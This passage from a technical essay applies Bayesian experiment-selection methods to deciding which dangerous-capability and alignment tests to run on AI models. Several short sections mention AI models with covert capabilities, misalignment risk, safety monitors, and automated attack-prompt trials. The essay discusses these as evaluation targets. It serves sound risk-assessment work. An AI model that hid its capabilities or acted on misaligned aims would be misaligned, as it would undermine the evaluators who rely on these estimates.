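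New models can also differ from old ones in ways that no index captures. When Smola held out a whole family of related models, the correlations usually predicted that family's scores less accurately than the scores of randomly chosen models. If a method relies on links between benchmarks, Ling and colleagues recommend testing it on models that were not used to fit it, and running a benchmark directly if the predictions are unreliable.

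### Correlations from descriptions

The evaluator can use a new test's description to estimate its correlations with other tests before it has any scores. A text encoder converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The evaluator can then reuse the Gaussian process formula for filter settings, replacing the difference between two settings with the distance d between two embeddings, so the correlation between the two tests is exp(−ζ d²). If the embeddings have length 1, d² equals 2(1 − c), where c is their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical embeddings and 0 for unrelated ones.

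The evaluator can set ζ using benchmarks that do have past scores. Suppose two of them have a partial correlation of 0.7 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, so that d² is 0.4. Then ζ = −ln(0.7)/0.4 = 0.89. A new test with a similarity of 0.6 to one of these benchmarks has a d² of 0.8, so its estimated partial correlation with that benchmark is 0.49. In practice, the evaluator would fit ζ to the partial correlations of many pairs, because a ζ fitted to population correlations would overstate the spillover for every new test.

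Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) found that descriptions of skills from the same area of mathematics have similar embeddings. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, they then use a version of this approach to decide which mathematical skills to test.

Tests with similar descriptions can still produce different results. A model that refuses to write a phishing email may be excellent at recognising one, even though the two tasks are close in meaning. Conversely, long software projects and AI research may share little vocabulary but require many of the same skills. The formula also never gives a negative correlation, so it cannot represent a trade-off like the one between agentic tasks and mathematics in Epoch AI's second component. Embeddings are a reasonable starting point for new tests, but past scores should replace them as soon as enough exist.

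### Asking experts for conditional estimates

No score matrix has a column for questions about real-world harm. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to connect such a question to a benchmark. The experts saw five hacking tasks of increasing difficulty, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, they estimated how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a language model's help if that task were the hardest the model could solve. They answered alone, saw and discussed one another's answers, and then revised their estimates, which the researchers averaged.

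The experts were told to assume a 25 percent chance of success without a language model. They put the chance at 30 to 35 percent with the models of the time, and at 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. They disagreed widely. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two experts' responses because those experts had misunderstood the questions.

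*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a similar procedure for whole risk models, which often contain tens of uncertain quantities. Experts estimate each quantity at five levels of capability, again in two rounds with a discussion in between.

These answers are conditional estimates, and an evaluator can convert them into covariances by adding a probability for each capability level. Here is a hypothetical case with three levels and two risks:

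| Capability level | Evaluator's probability | Attackers' success rate | Chance of a dangerous speed-up in AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 15% |
| 3 | 25% | 60% | 30% |

The averages are level 2, 42.5 percent and 17.5 percent. To get the covariance between two columns, the evaluator multiplies their deviations from these averages at each level, then takes the probability-weighted average of the products. Capability and attack success have a covariance of 0.25 × (−1) × (−12.5) + 0.25 × 1 × 17.5 = 7.5. The two risks have a covariance of 81, although nobody asked the experts how the risks relate.

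Part of each risk's variance comes from differences between capability levels, and the rest is the uncertainty that would remain if the evaluator knew the level. For attack success, the first part is 119. Without the remaining uncertainty, the correlation between capability and attack success would be 0.97. It falls to 0.72 if the remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and to 0.47 if the standard deviation is 20 points. An evaluator who records only the experts' average answers, and not how unsure they are or how much they disagree, will therefore greatly overestimate the spillover. With 10 points of independent remaining uncertainty on each risk, the correlation between the two risks is 0.44.

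This method also requires fewer judgements when there are many questions. With 30 risk questions, an evaluator would have to estimate 435 correlations separately, but this method needs only 150 conditional estimates, one for each question at each of five capability levels. It needs fewer because it assumes that the risks are linked only through capability.

When there are only a few questions, the evaluator can ask an expert about pairs directly. In the example with three risks, the evaluator could ask, "If you learned that the true value for software work was one unit higher than you thought, how much would you raise your estimate for cyberattack?" The answer is a slope, and multiplying it by the variance of the true value for software work gives the covariance. That variance is 1, so an answer of 0.8 gives the covariance of 0.8 used in the example. If the question refers to a test score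 instead of the true value, the same expert should answer 0.4, because half the variance of the score is noise. The evaluator must then multiply by the variance of the score, which is 2, to get the same covariance. Using the wrong variance would halve or double the covariance.

The evaluator can check the expert's answer by asking the question in reverse. Both answers should imply the same covariance, and if they don't, the expert should reconsider them. The evaluator can also ask how uncertain the expert would still be about cyberattack after learning the truth about software work. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation would fall from 1 to 0.6. An expert who expects it to fall only to 0.9 implies a correlation of about 0.44.

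### Checking that the matrix is valid

Correlations that look plausible one pair at a time can be impossible together. Suppose the experts agree on a correlation of 0.8 between software work and each of the other two risks, but put the correlation between cyberattack and AI research at 0.2 instead of 0.4. The combination "cyberattack plus AI research minus 1.6 times software work" would then have a variance of −0.16, but a variance can't be negative. If two of the correlations are 0.8, the third has to be at least 0.28.

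For a larger matrix, the evaluator calculates the eigenvalues, which are the variances along the matrix's principal components. If any eigenvalue is negative, the matrix is invalid. Smola repairs matrices estimated from past scores by raising any eigenvalue below a tiny positive threshold to that threshold, then rescaling the matrix so that each benchmark's variance is 1 again. This repair changes the correlations of 0.8 in the experts' matrix to 0.78 and the correlation of 0.2 to 0.21.

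The changes are small, but the repaired matrix is barely valid. It implies that if the evaluator knew the true values for software work and cyberattack, they would know the value for AI research almost exactly, which no expert said. When the correlations come from experts, it is better to show them the contradiction and ask which answer they would change. Another option is to shrink all the correlations. For example, multiplying them by 0.9 gives 0.72, 0.72 and 0.18, which is valid and leaves some uncertainty about AI research.

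### Several risks that depend on one capability estimate

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risks from misalignment and from automated research separately, but a capability estimate matters to both. Anthropic's argument about misalignment begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that those capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

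Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in October for METR, an independent evaluation group, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight, so an error in Anthropic's capability estimate could have carried over into the review.

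METR's judgements about automated research have also depended on models' capabilities. In May, METR (2026) found the evidence in Anthropic's previous risk report inadequate, but still agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research because other evidence indicated that the model could not do it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

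Evidence that these models were more capable than they appeared would therefore raise the estimates for both risks, and such evidence could well exist. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the August report, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities from the results. It thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the trend from earlier models. If that trend was misleading, the estimates for both risks were probably too low. A harder set of software tasks would inform both decisions, and an evaluator who treated the two risks as independent would undervalue it.

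The strength of these links can change as models improve. Suppose the chance of severe harm from misalignment is the chance that a model could cause it multiplied by the chance that it would try. If the model has a 5 percent chance of being capable of the harm, an alignment test that lowers the estimated chance that it would try from 20 to 10 percent lowers the estimated risk by half a percentage point. If the chance that it is capable is 50 percent, the same result lowers the estimated risk by 5 points. An evaluator who used a covariance matrix based on experts' views of a weak model would therefore greatly undervalue alignment tests on a strong one, and should ask the experts for new conditional estimates when capabilities have risen substantially.

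## Priors with shared factors and nested groups

Specifying correlations one pair at a time takes many judgements and can produce an invalid matrix. A hierarchical prior avoids both problems because it models each question as a combination of parts shared with other questions and one part of its own. The evaluator then only has to estimate how much each kind of part varies.

### Building each question from parts

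A simple version has three parts:

θ_j = general ability + domain effect + own effect

All questions share the general ability. Questions in one domain, such as cyber, also share a domain effect, and each question j has its own effect, which no other question shares. The three parts are independent normal variables. Suppose their variances are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so each question has a variance of 1. Two questions in the same domain share the first two parts, so their covariance, and here also their correlation, is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Questions in different domains share only the general ability, so their correlation is 0.5. The three variances determine the whole covariance matrix, which is always valid because a sum of independent parts cannot have a negative variance.

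Scores from earlier models can be used to estimate the three variances. The average covariance between questions in different domains estimates the general variance, the extra covariance within domains estimates the domain variance, and the remaining variance is that of the questions' own effects. For a new model, standard benchmarks may already have reduced the variance of general ability from 0.5 to 0.1. The correlation between two questions then falls to 0.67 within a domain and 0.17 across domains.

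Updating divides the difference between a score and its expected value among the parts in proportion to their variances. With a noise variance of 1, a score has a total variance of 2. If the score is 1 lower than expected, the estimate of general ability falls by 0.5/2 = 0.25, the domain effect by 0.15 and the own effect by 0.10, and the remaining 0.50 counts as noise. The estimate therefore falls by 0.50 for the tested question, 0.40 for other questions in its domain, and 0.25 for questions in other domains.

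More scores help show which part was responsible. Suppose the evaluator tests two questions in different domains, and one score is 1 lower than expected while the other is 1 higher. The estimate of general ability doesn't change. The estimates of the two domain effects move by 0.20 in opposite directions, and those of the own effects move by 0.13. If both questions were in the same domain, the estimate of the domain effect wouldn't change either, and those of the own effects would move by 0.17 each.

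### Repeating one question or testing several

An evaluator with four tests to spend on a domain could run the same test four times or test four different questions once. The choice matters most for questions that nobody tests. Suppose the evaluator spreads n tests evenly over m questions in a domain. The average score then has a variance of 0.8 + 0.2/m + 1/n and a covariance of 0.8 with any untested question in that domain, so the variance left on the untested question is

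1 − 0.64 / (0.8 + 0.2/m + 1/n)

The noise term, 1/n, depends only on the total number of tests, so testing more questions shrinks the 0.2/m term without adding noise. The table gives the variance left on an untested question in the tested domain and in another domain, along with the limits for unlimited tests.

| Tests | Same domain, 4 tests | Same domain, limit | Another domain, 4 tests | Another domain, limit |
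|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question, repeated | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Different questions, once each | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Repeating one test cannot separate that question's own effect from the parts it shares, so the limit is much higher in the first row. The difference after four tests is still modest. If an untested question in the domain is 0.5 away from its decision threshold, four different tests are worth 0.117 units to that decision and four repetitions are worth 0.102. An evaluator who wants to learn about a domain it cannot test at all should spread tests over several others. One test in each of four other domains would leave a variance of 0.71.

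The knowledge gradient spreads tests across questions without a special rule. After one test of question A, a second test of A would have an update size of 0.33 for an untested question in the same domain, while a first test of question B would have one of 0.37. If that untested question is exactly at its threshold and no other decision is open, the test of B is worth 13 percent more. Repeating A is then better only if preparing a new test makes testing B over 13 percent more expensive than repeating A.

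Repeating a test also makes sense when the decision about the tested question matters most. Testing a question four times leaves it with a variance of 0.20, compared with 0.32 if three of the four tests go to its neighbours.

### Weighted features instead of nested groups

With nested groups, the two lowest correlations among any three questions have to be equal. The example with three risks breaks this rule, because software work has a correlation of 0.8 with both cyberattack and AI research, which have a correlation of 0.4 with each other. Software work would have to share a domain with both, which would put all three in one domain and raise the 0.4 to 0.8.

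A linear belief model is more flexible. It treats each question as a weighted sum of features, and the evaluator holds a joint normal belief about the value of each feature. The general and domain parts are features with weights of 0 or 1. With other weights, two features and an own effect reproduce the three-risk example exactly:

| Question | Weight on software ability | Weight on specialisation | Variance of own effect |
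|---|---|---|---|
| Software work | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyberattack | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| AI research | 0.8 | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Both features have a variance of 1. The covariance between cyberattack and AI research is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.4, as required. The opposite signs on specialisation mean that, at any given level of software ability, this prior implies a trade-off between cyberattack and AI research.

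If x is the list of weights for the tested question and C is the covariance matrix of the features, the update is

new feature means = old feature means + Cx (y − expected score) / (λ + xᵀCx)

Here the own effects count as extra features. If a cyberattack test returns a score 1 lower than expected, the estimate of software ability falls by 0.8/2 = 0.40 and that of specialisation by 0.245. The fall in software ability lowers the estimate for AI research by 0.32, and the fall in specialisation raises it by 0.12, so it falls by 0.20 overall. The full covariance matrix gives the same answer.

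The model's main practical benefit is that it needs little memory. Negoescu, Frazier and Powell (2011) first used it with the knowledge gradient in *The Knowledge-Gradient Algorithm for Sequencing Experiments in Drug Discovery*. In their problem, a chemist can attach different chemical groups at several sites on a base molecule, and the model adds up the groups' contributions. They demonstrated the method on 87,120 compounds, for which a full covariance matrix would have about 7.6 billion entries. Li, Liu and Powell (2014) explain in *The Knowledge Gradient Policy Using A Sparse Additive Belief Model* that a program needs to store only the covariances of the features and can calculate one row of the large matrix at a time.

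An evaluator should keep the own effects, even though omitting them simplifies the calculation. Without them, enough tests of other questions would reduce an untested question's variance to zero, and the evaluator would become certain about a skill that nobody had measured. With the variances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the variance of an untested question stays at or above 0.20.

### When most features are irrelevant

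Evaluators can describe a test by hundreds of features, such as the programming languages it involves, the number of steps, the tools it allows and the length of the instructions. Most of these will have little effect on the score, but nobody knows in advance which matter. Li and colleagues therefore add a belief about whether each feature, or group of features, belongs in the model.

Their method relies on the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. After each measurement, the method does the following:

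1. Refit the Lasso to all the scores so far.
2. For every group of features, add one to its "in" count if the Lasso kept the group, or to its "out" count if the Lasso dropped it. Both counts start at 1, so a group that the Lasso kept in seven of eight rounds has a probability of 8/10 of belonging in the model.
3. Combine the Lasso's coefficients with the previous belief about them, weighting each by its precision.

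The knowledge gradient of a test is then an average over all the possible sets of relevant groups:

value of test x = Σ_S P(S) × h_S(x)

where P(S) is the probability that S is the right set and h_S(x) is the ordinary knowledge gradient if it is. Ten groups have 1,024 possible sets and twenty have about a million, so Li and colleagues suggest calculating only the most probable ones.

The additive version replaces each weight with a smooth curve, so the effect of task length on the score, for example, can be steep at first and then level off. The method builds each curve from several short polynomial pieces and treats their coefficients as one group, so the Lasso keeps or drops the whole curve. Another extension adds terms for pairs of features. An evaluator would need such a term if a cyberattack required both coding and planning, because a plain sum would let great skill at one make up for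 having none at the other.

Irrelevant features turn out to be cheap. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the squared error of the estimated coefficients is at most a constant times

(noise variance) × s d² log(p) / n

where s is the number of relevant groups, d the size of the largest group, p the total number of groups and n the number of measurements. Because p enters only through its logarithm, going from 100 candidate groups to 10,000 merely doubles the bound. Curves are harder to learn than weights. Eight times as many measurements reduce the bound on their squared error by a factor of four, instead of eight. The proof also assumes that the experimenter starts with a good stock of historical data.

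Li and colleagues simulated 100 options with 100 features, of which only the first 20 affected the value. They gave each policy 200 measurements and averaged the results over 300 runs, with a noise standard deviation of either 5 or 30 percent of the range of true values. For the first several measurements, the sparse method did no better than choosing at random, because the Lasso had not yet selected the important features. It then did far better than both random choice and the knowledge gradient with an ordinary linear model. An evaluator who can run only a handful of tests may never get past this early stage, unless they already know from earlier models' data which features matter.

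The method can also understate its uncertainty, because the third step counts the same scores repeatedly. Each Lasso fit uses every score so far, and the method combines that fit with a belief that already includes the earlier fits. Apart from some extra variance that the penalty adds, ten equally informative scores would count as 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55, making the standard deviation less than half what it should be. This might do little harm for ranking options, but an evaluator near a decision threshold could stop testing much too soon.

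### Averages at several levels

All of the models so far require somebody to specify variances or choose features. Mes, Powell and Frazier (2009), in *Hierarchical Knowledge-Gradient for Sequential Sampling*, need only the groups. They designed their method for choosing the best of a very large number of options, and it keeps a separate average for each option, each group and each larger group. The estimate for an option is a weighted sum of these averages, with

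weight of level g ∝ 1 / (variance of the average at level g + bias_g²)

A large group's average has low variance because it includes many scores, but it may be biased because the group's members differ. The method estimates this bias as the difference between the group's average and the option's own average. If nobody has tested the option, the method replaces the option's own average with that of the smallest group that has data.

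For example, suppose a developer is choosing among nine safeguard configurations, made up of three kinds of monitor with three strictness settings each. One trial of each, with a noise variance of 4, gives these scores:

| Monitor | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| B | 11 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 8 | 9 |

The overall average is 10. A single score varies more around a group's average than around the true value of its own configuration, because the configurations in the group differ from one another. Mes and colleagues therefore add the mean squared difference between the members' averages and the group's average to the variance of a single score. This gives a variance of 4.67 around the average for monitor A and 5.33 around the overall average. Dividing each by the number of scores in that average gives variances of 1.56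 and 0.59 for the averages themselves.

The leading configuration, A1, has an average of 12 and a variance of 4. The average for monitor A is 1 lower and the overall average is 2 lower, so the three weights are proportional to 1/4, 1/(1.56 + 1) and 1/(0.59 + 4). The estimate for A1 is 0.29 × 12 + 0.46 × 11 + 0.25 × 10 = 11.0.

If a second trial of A1 scores 15, A1's own average rises to 13.5, the average for monitor A to 12, and the overall average to 10.5. The biases grow to 1.5 and 3, the weight on A1's own average rises to 56 percent, and A1's estimate becomes 12.7. The estimate for A2, the same monitor at its second setting, also rises, from 10.6 to 10.9.

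The weights move from coarse to fine levels as data accumulate. The next table shows what would happen to A1 if every configuration had the same number of trials and all averages kept their values from the first round.

| Trials of each configuration | Weight on A1's own average | Weight on monitor A | Weight on overall average | Estimate for A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 46% | 25% | 11.0 |
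| 4 | 51% | 37% | 12% | 11.4 |
| 20 | 81% | 15% | 4% | 11.8 |
| 100 | 95% | 4% | 1% | 11.9 |

More trials reduce the variance of every average but don't change the biases of the two group averages. The configuration's own average has no such bias, so it eventually gets nearly all the weight.

### Choosing the next trial from the averages

To calculate a knowledge gradient, the developer needs to know how far a trial is likely to move each estimate. Powell notes in *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient* that a new score can change the weights as well as the averages. The exact new weights depend on a score the developer has not seen yet, so Mes and colleagues predict them by counting the extra trial in the variances but keeping the current biases. Each estimate then becomes a straight line in Z, and the same sum over crossing lines gives the value of the trial.

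After the first round of trials, another trial of A1 has an update size of 0.74 for A1, 0.36 for A2 and 0.15 for B2. Spillover is largest between configurations that share the most levels, although nobody specified any correlations. Keeping the biases fixed makes the prediction slightly inaccurate. It would have put A1 at 12.4 after a score of 15, compared with the actual 12.7.

The resulting policy explores broadly before it narrows down. Mes and colleagues describe a case with eight options in a binary tree, grouped into pairs, then fours, then the whole set. The policy chooses the first option to measure at random. It generally chooses the second from the opposite half of the tree, where options have the least in common with the first. After that, it measures options from pairs with no measurements yet, starting in the half with the higher estimates.

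With unlimited measurements, the method will find the best option. Mes and colleagues prove this in much the same way as Frazier and colleagues did for correlated beliefs, by showing that the policy always returns to an option it has neglected. Every option is therefore measured infinitely many times, so each option's own average converges to its true value, and any level that is still biased loses all its weight. Choosing each measurement takes about as many computational steps as it does with a covariance matrix.

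The method weights the averages as if they were independent evidence, which is an approximation because each score enters the average at every level. After the first trial, all three averages for that configuration are the same single score, and no bias is visible. If that score has a variance of 4 at each level, the method would report a variance of 4/3 for the estimate, but the correct variance is 4. According to Mes and colleagues, earlier empirical work found that these weights were close to optimal. That supports the estimates but not the reported variances, and an evaluator would need accurate variances to judge the chance that a risk exceeds a threshold.

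The biases are also unreliable when there are few scores. In the example, B2's score of 10 happened to equal the overall average, so the method treated that average as an unbiased estimate for B2 and gave it about two-thirds of the weight. The second trial of A1 then raised the estimate for B2 by 0.29, almost as much as the 0.32 for A2, which uses the same monitor as A1. With a prior that fixes the variance of each part, one coincidence would not distort the weights in this way.

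In their simulations, Mes and colleagues treated the correlated knowledge gradient with a perfectly known covariance matrix as an upper bound on the performance of their own hierarchical method. The hierarchical method is therefore most useful when good covariance estimates are unavailable and trials are cheap and plentiful, as when a developer automatically tries thousands of attack prompts that fall into natural families. For a few expensive tests of dangerous capabilities, a prior with explicit parts is safer.

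### Hierarchical analysis of AI evaluations

AI evaluators already fit models with shared parts, mostly to analyse results they have collected. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the UK AI Security Institute's framework and software package for doing this. The framework fits multilevel Bayesian regression models, so tasks can sit within domains and the results for one task inform the estimates for others. It covers both question-and-answer benchmarks and tests of AI agents, and its designers intended it to work even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Evaluators can also use its formal model comparisons to check whether adding a domain effect improves the fit.

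HiBayES helps an evaluator interpret results, but it doesn't choose the next test. The study of novices doing biology tasks likewise used its multilevel model for analysis. The Institute's stopping tool determines when an evaluation has run long enough, and HSPR chooses which software engineering task to run next. However, both are designed to produce precise scores, and neither takes into account which decisions a test could change.

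Using a hierarchical analysis to choose tests takes little extra work. Software for Bayesian models usually returns thousands of random draws from the posterior, each with a value for every question. The covariances between questions across these draws form the matrix that the knowledge gradient uses.

For example, take the variances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 again, and suppose an evaluator has tested four different cyber questions once each. Two decisions remain, one about a fifth cyber question and one about a biology question, and both estimates are exactly at their thresholds. After the four tests, the variance is 0.42 for the cyber question and 0.77 for the biology question, and their covariance is 0.14. Counting spillover, testing the cyber question is worth 0.19 units and testing the biology question is worth 0.27. The evaluator should test the biology question next, mainly because the earlier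 cyber tests reduced its variance much less.

These values depend on the variances of the parts, which may be hard to estimate from a single evaluation. If an evaluator estimated the variance of the domain effects from only three domains, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 0.27 to 39 times the estimate, even if the evaluator had measured all three effects perfectly. The variance of general ability is even harder to estimate. One new model has only one level of general ability, so more tests on that model cannot show how much general ability varies between models.

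## Learning the correlations while testing

Correlations are as hard to learn from a single model as the variance of general ability. In the example with three risks, suppose an evaluator tests enough to know the true values, which are 2.5 for software work, 0.6 for cyberattack and −0.5 for AI research. These differ from the prior means by 1.0, 0.5 and −0.3. The evaluator has only these three deviations from which to estimate the six separate entries of the covariance matrix. In the best-fitting matrix, each entry is the product of two deviations, so every correlation is exactly 1 or −1. Further tests would only measure the same three values again.

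An evaluator can learn more from one model by using a prior with few parameters, because many pairs of questions then provide evidence about the same number. For example, an evaluator might measure 15 skills, each with a written exam and an agentic task, and assume that the correlation between the two versions is the same for every skill. If the skills are otherwise unrelated and the measured correlation is 0.6, the 95 percent confidence interval is still wide, from 0.13 to 0.85, even with perfect measurements. If an agentic skill is 0.1 from its decision threshold, and the prior variance and noise variance are both 1, the written exam is worth 0.006 units at a correlation of 0.13 and 0.19 units at 0.85.

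This estimate also leaves out general ability, because a generally able model does better on all 30 measures, which shows up as a higher average rather than a correlation.

### Fitting the prior to the first results

The usual approach is to assume a formula for the correlations, such as exp(−ζ d²), where d is the distance between two test descriptions, and to estimate its parameters during testing:

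1. Run a first round of tests spread across the questions.
2. Find the parameter values that best explain the scores.
3. Choose the next test with the knowledge gradient, add its result and estimate the parameters again.

The first round should include a few closely related questions. If all the questions are far apart, their correlations will be near zero, and we will learn from the scores only that ζ is not very small. A few repeated runs are also necessary, because with a single run of each test we cannot separate measurement noise from the part of a question that is unique to it.

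In the second step, maximum likelihood chooses the parameters under which the observed scores were most probable. If S is the covariance matrix of the scores, including noise, the quantity to maximise is

−½ (y − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (y − μ) − ½ log det S

The first term is highest when the matrix makes the scores unsurprising. The second counts against matrices that would make almost any scores unsurprising.

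Maximum likelihood is very unstable with few scores. In a simple example, two questions each have a variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, and their correlation can be anywhere from 0 to 1. If both scores are 1 higher than expected, the estimated correlation is 1. If one is 1 higher and the other is 1 lower, the estimate is 0. The evidence is weak in both cases. The two high scores, for instance, are only 1.36 times as probable under a correlation of 1 as under a correlation of 0.

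Maximum posterior estimation fixes this by adding the logarithm of a prior density for the parameter. If earlier models suggest a correlation of about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.15, the two estimates become 0.51 and 0.49. The prior matters less as scores accumulate.

Afkanpour and colleagues use this kind of loop to evaluate mathematical skills. They first score about two randomly chosen skills, fit a Gaussian process, and refit it after each new score. They also compress each skill's embedding from 512 numbers to a few, because Gaussian processes are hard to fit in so many dimensions. An evaluator who starts with so few scores should take the initial value of ζ from earlier models.

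*Optimal learning for sequential sampling with non-parametric beliefs* (2014) offers an alternative when the form of the correlations is unknown. Its method combines the knowledge gradient with kernel estimators, which are weighted averages of the scores at nearby options, and finds the best option as the number of measurements goes to infinity.

### Treating the whole matrix as unknown

Qu, Ryzhov and Fu (2012), in *Ranking and Selection with Unknown Correlation Structures*, tried to learn every entry of the covariance matrix along with the means. They called their method PLUCK, for Projected Learning of Unknown Correlations with Knowledge gradients. In 2015 they published a journal version with Zi Ding, *Sequential Selection with Unknown Correlation Structures*.

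PLUCK starts from a normal-Wishart prior, which is a joint distribution for the means and the precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix). It has four parameters:

- θ, the estimated means
- q, the confidence in those means, on the scale of a number of observations
- B, a matrix of summed squares and products of past deviations from the mean
- b, which works like the number of observations behind B

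If the experimenter could observe all K options at once, updating would be easy. With a full set of results Y, the new matrix is

new B = B + [q / (q + 1)] (Y − θ)(Y − θ)ᵀ

When two options both do better than expected, the product of their deviations is positive, which raises their covariance. But a single test returns only one entry of Y, so there is no such product to add. The exact posterior is then no longer normal-Wishart, and it becomes harder to work with after every test.

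Qu and colleagues therefore replace it after each test with the closest normal-Wishart distribution. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average log ratio of the two probability densities. The confidence q rises by 1/K, because the test covered one option out of K, and b rises by an amount between 0 and 1 that a short numerical search finds. If option x returned the score y, the new estimate for option j is

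new θ_j = θ_j + (B_jx / B_xx) × (y − θ_x) / (1 + q b′ / (b′ − K + 1))

where b′ is the new value of b. The ratio B_jx / B_xx is the slope of a regression line, just as it is when the correlations are known.

Despite its name, the method learns these slopes only in a limited way. Qu (2014), in *Simulation Optimization*, points out that a test of x leaves the ratio B_jx / B_xx unchanged. The test does change the estimated variance of x, which changes the correlation between x and j regardless of how j performed. Suppose two options have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. If a very surprising score on the first raises its estimated variance by 50 percent, the correlation rises to 0.68. If an unsurprising score lowers that variance by 20 percent, the correlation falls to 0.56.

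The method can even strengthen a wrong correlation. If the prior makes two options negatively correlated when they are really alike, a high score on the first lowers the estimate for the second. A high score on the second is then a big surprise, so the update makes the correlation more negative. An exact calculation would recognize that the second estimate had fallen only because of the assumed correlation, but replacing the exact posterior with a normal-Wishart distribution discards that information.

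To choose the next test, PLUCK uses the same sum over crossing lines as the knowledge gradient with known correlations, but with Student's t-distribution in place of the normal. This distribution is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails, so it gives large surprises a higher probability. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, m = b − K + 1, and it approaches the normal distribution as m grows. If g_m is the density and G_m the cumulative probability, the function f(−c) becomes

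f_m(−c) = [(m + c²) / (m − 1)] g_m(c) − c (1 − G_m(c))

The calculation takes about as long as before. An evaluator with a separate decision for each risk could make the same substitution in each term of the sum.

### The wind-farm experiments

Qu and colleagues tested PLUCK on finding the windiest of 64 sites on an 8-by-8 grid, with grids in California, Texas, Iowa and Washington. They fitted a multivariate normal distribution to 1,800 days of wind speeds, treated it as the truth, and drew simulated measurements from it. Each policy had 100 measurements. The table gives the final opportunity cost in terms of average wind speed, averaged over 1,000 runs.

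| Experiment | PLUCK | Correlations treated as known | Always measure the apparent best | Screen, then measure equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.085 | 0.219 | 0.195 | 0.266 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.104 | 0.143 | 0.242 |
| 3 | 0.077 | 0.143 | 0.272 | 0.240 |
| 4 | 0.092 | 0.125 | 0.178 | 0.350 |

PLUCK's opportunity cost was 27 to 97 percent lower than that of the knowledge gradient with known correlations. The policy that always measured the site that looked best also used PLUCK's updating equations, so PLUCK's advantage over it came from choosing better measurements.

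The set-up favoured a method that could recover from a bad start. Qu and colleagues deliberately built the prior from a few data points, so that the site that looked best was quite different from the one that was best. They do not report how many points they used, or exactly how they set the covariance matrix that the rival policy treated as known. The rival sometimes did worse after a few measurements than with none, which they attribute to inaccurate correlations. The experiment therefore shows the danger of fully trusting a poor matrix, but not how PLUCK would compare with a policy that had a good one.

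The experiment also doesn't isolate the benefit of learning correlations. PLUCK treats the variances as unknown too, and its confidence, q, grows slowly, rising by only 100/64, or about 1.6, after 100 measurements with 64 sites. New scores therefore keep a large weight, which would help PLUCK overcome a misleading prior even if it learned nothing about correlations. A cleaner experiment would hold the correlations fixed and leave the rest of PLUCK unchanged.

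Qu's dissertation repeats the comparison with 200 measurements in Kansas, Washington, Iowa and Oklahoma. PLUCK had a lower opportunity cost than the policy with known correlations in all four states, at 0.031 versus 0.127 in Kansas, 0.064 versus 0.092 in Washington, 0.051 versus 0.089 in Iowa and 0.051 versus 0.091 in Oklahoma. In one case that Qu mapped in detail, both policies measured the best site about equally often, but PLUCK's updated beliefs led to a better final choice.

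Qu also tested PLUCK on 20 queues with independent outputs, where the aim was to find the queue with the longest average wait. PLUCK again did better, with an opportunity cost of 0.32 compared with 0.47. Its advantage more likely came from its slower growth in confidence than from learning the similarities between the queues, which is Qu's explanation. Independent outputs have a true covariance of zero, so any correlations in the ten simulated runs used to set the prior covariances arose by chance.

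### How much the starting data still matter

Zhang and Song (2016), in *Moment Matching Based Conjugacy Approximation for Bayesian Ranking and Selection*, kept the normal-Wishart model but approximated the exact posterior by matching the expected values of the means and covariances instead of minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In their own wind-farm test in Washington, this reduced the opportunity cost from 0.089 to 0.044 with widely spaced sites and from 0.152 to 0.096 with moderately spaced ones.

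They also varied the number of complete observations behind the prior, in a problem with nine options whose true values were 1/9, 2/9 and so on up to 1. The noise variance was 1, and each policy had 1,000 measurements. With five starting observations, the final opportunity cost was 0.11 to 0.18 for PLUCK's update and 0.05 to 0.17 for moment matching, depending on the true correlations. Measuring all nine options equally often and picking the highest average would have given an opportunity cost of only about 0.03. With 25 starting observations, the final opportunity cost fell to between 0.02 and 0.06 for PLUCK's update and to 0.015 or less for moment matching. So 1,000 measurements did not make up for a poor prior, and an AI evaluator will usually have far fewer.

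Chen (2018), in *Stochastic Optimization*, proves that with a modified version of the moment-matching update, the estimated means converge to the true values if every option keeps receiving a minimum share of the measurements. But the modification steadily shrinks the covariances relative to the variances. The proof works because spillover between options fades and each estimate comes to depend on direct measurements, so it doesn't show that the method learns the correlations.

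### Is a test worth more when correlations are unknown?

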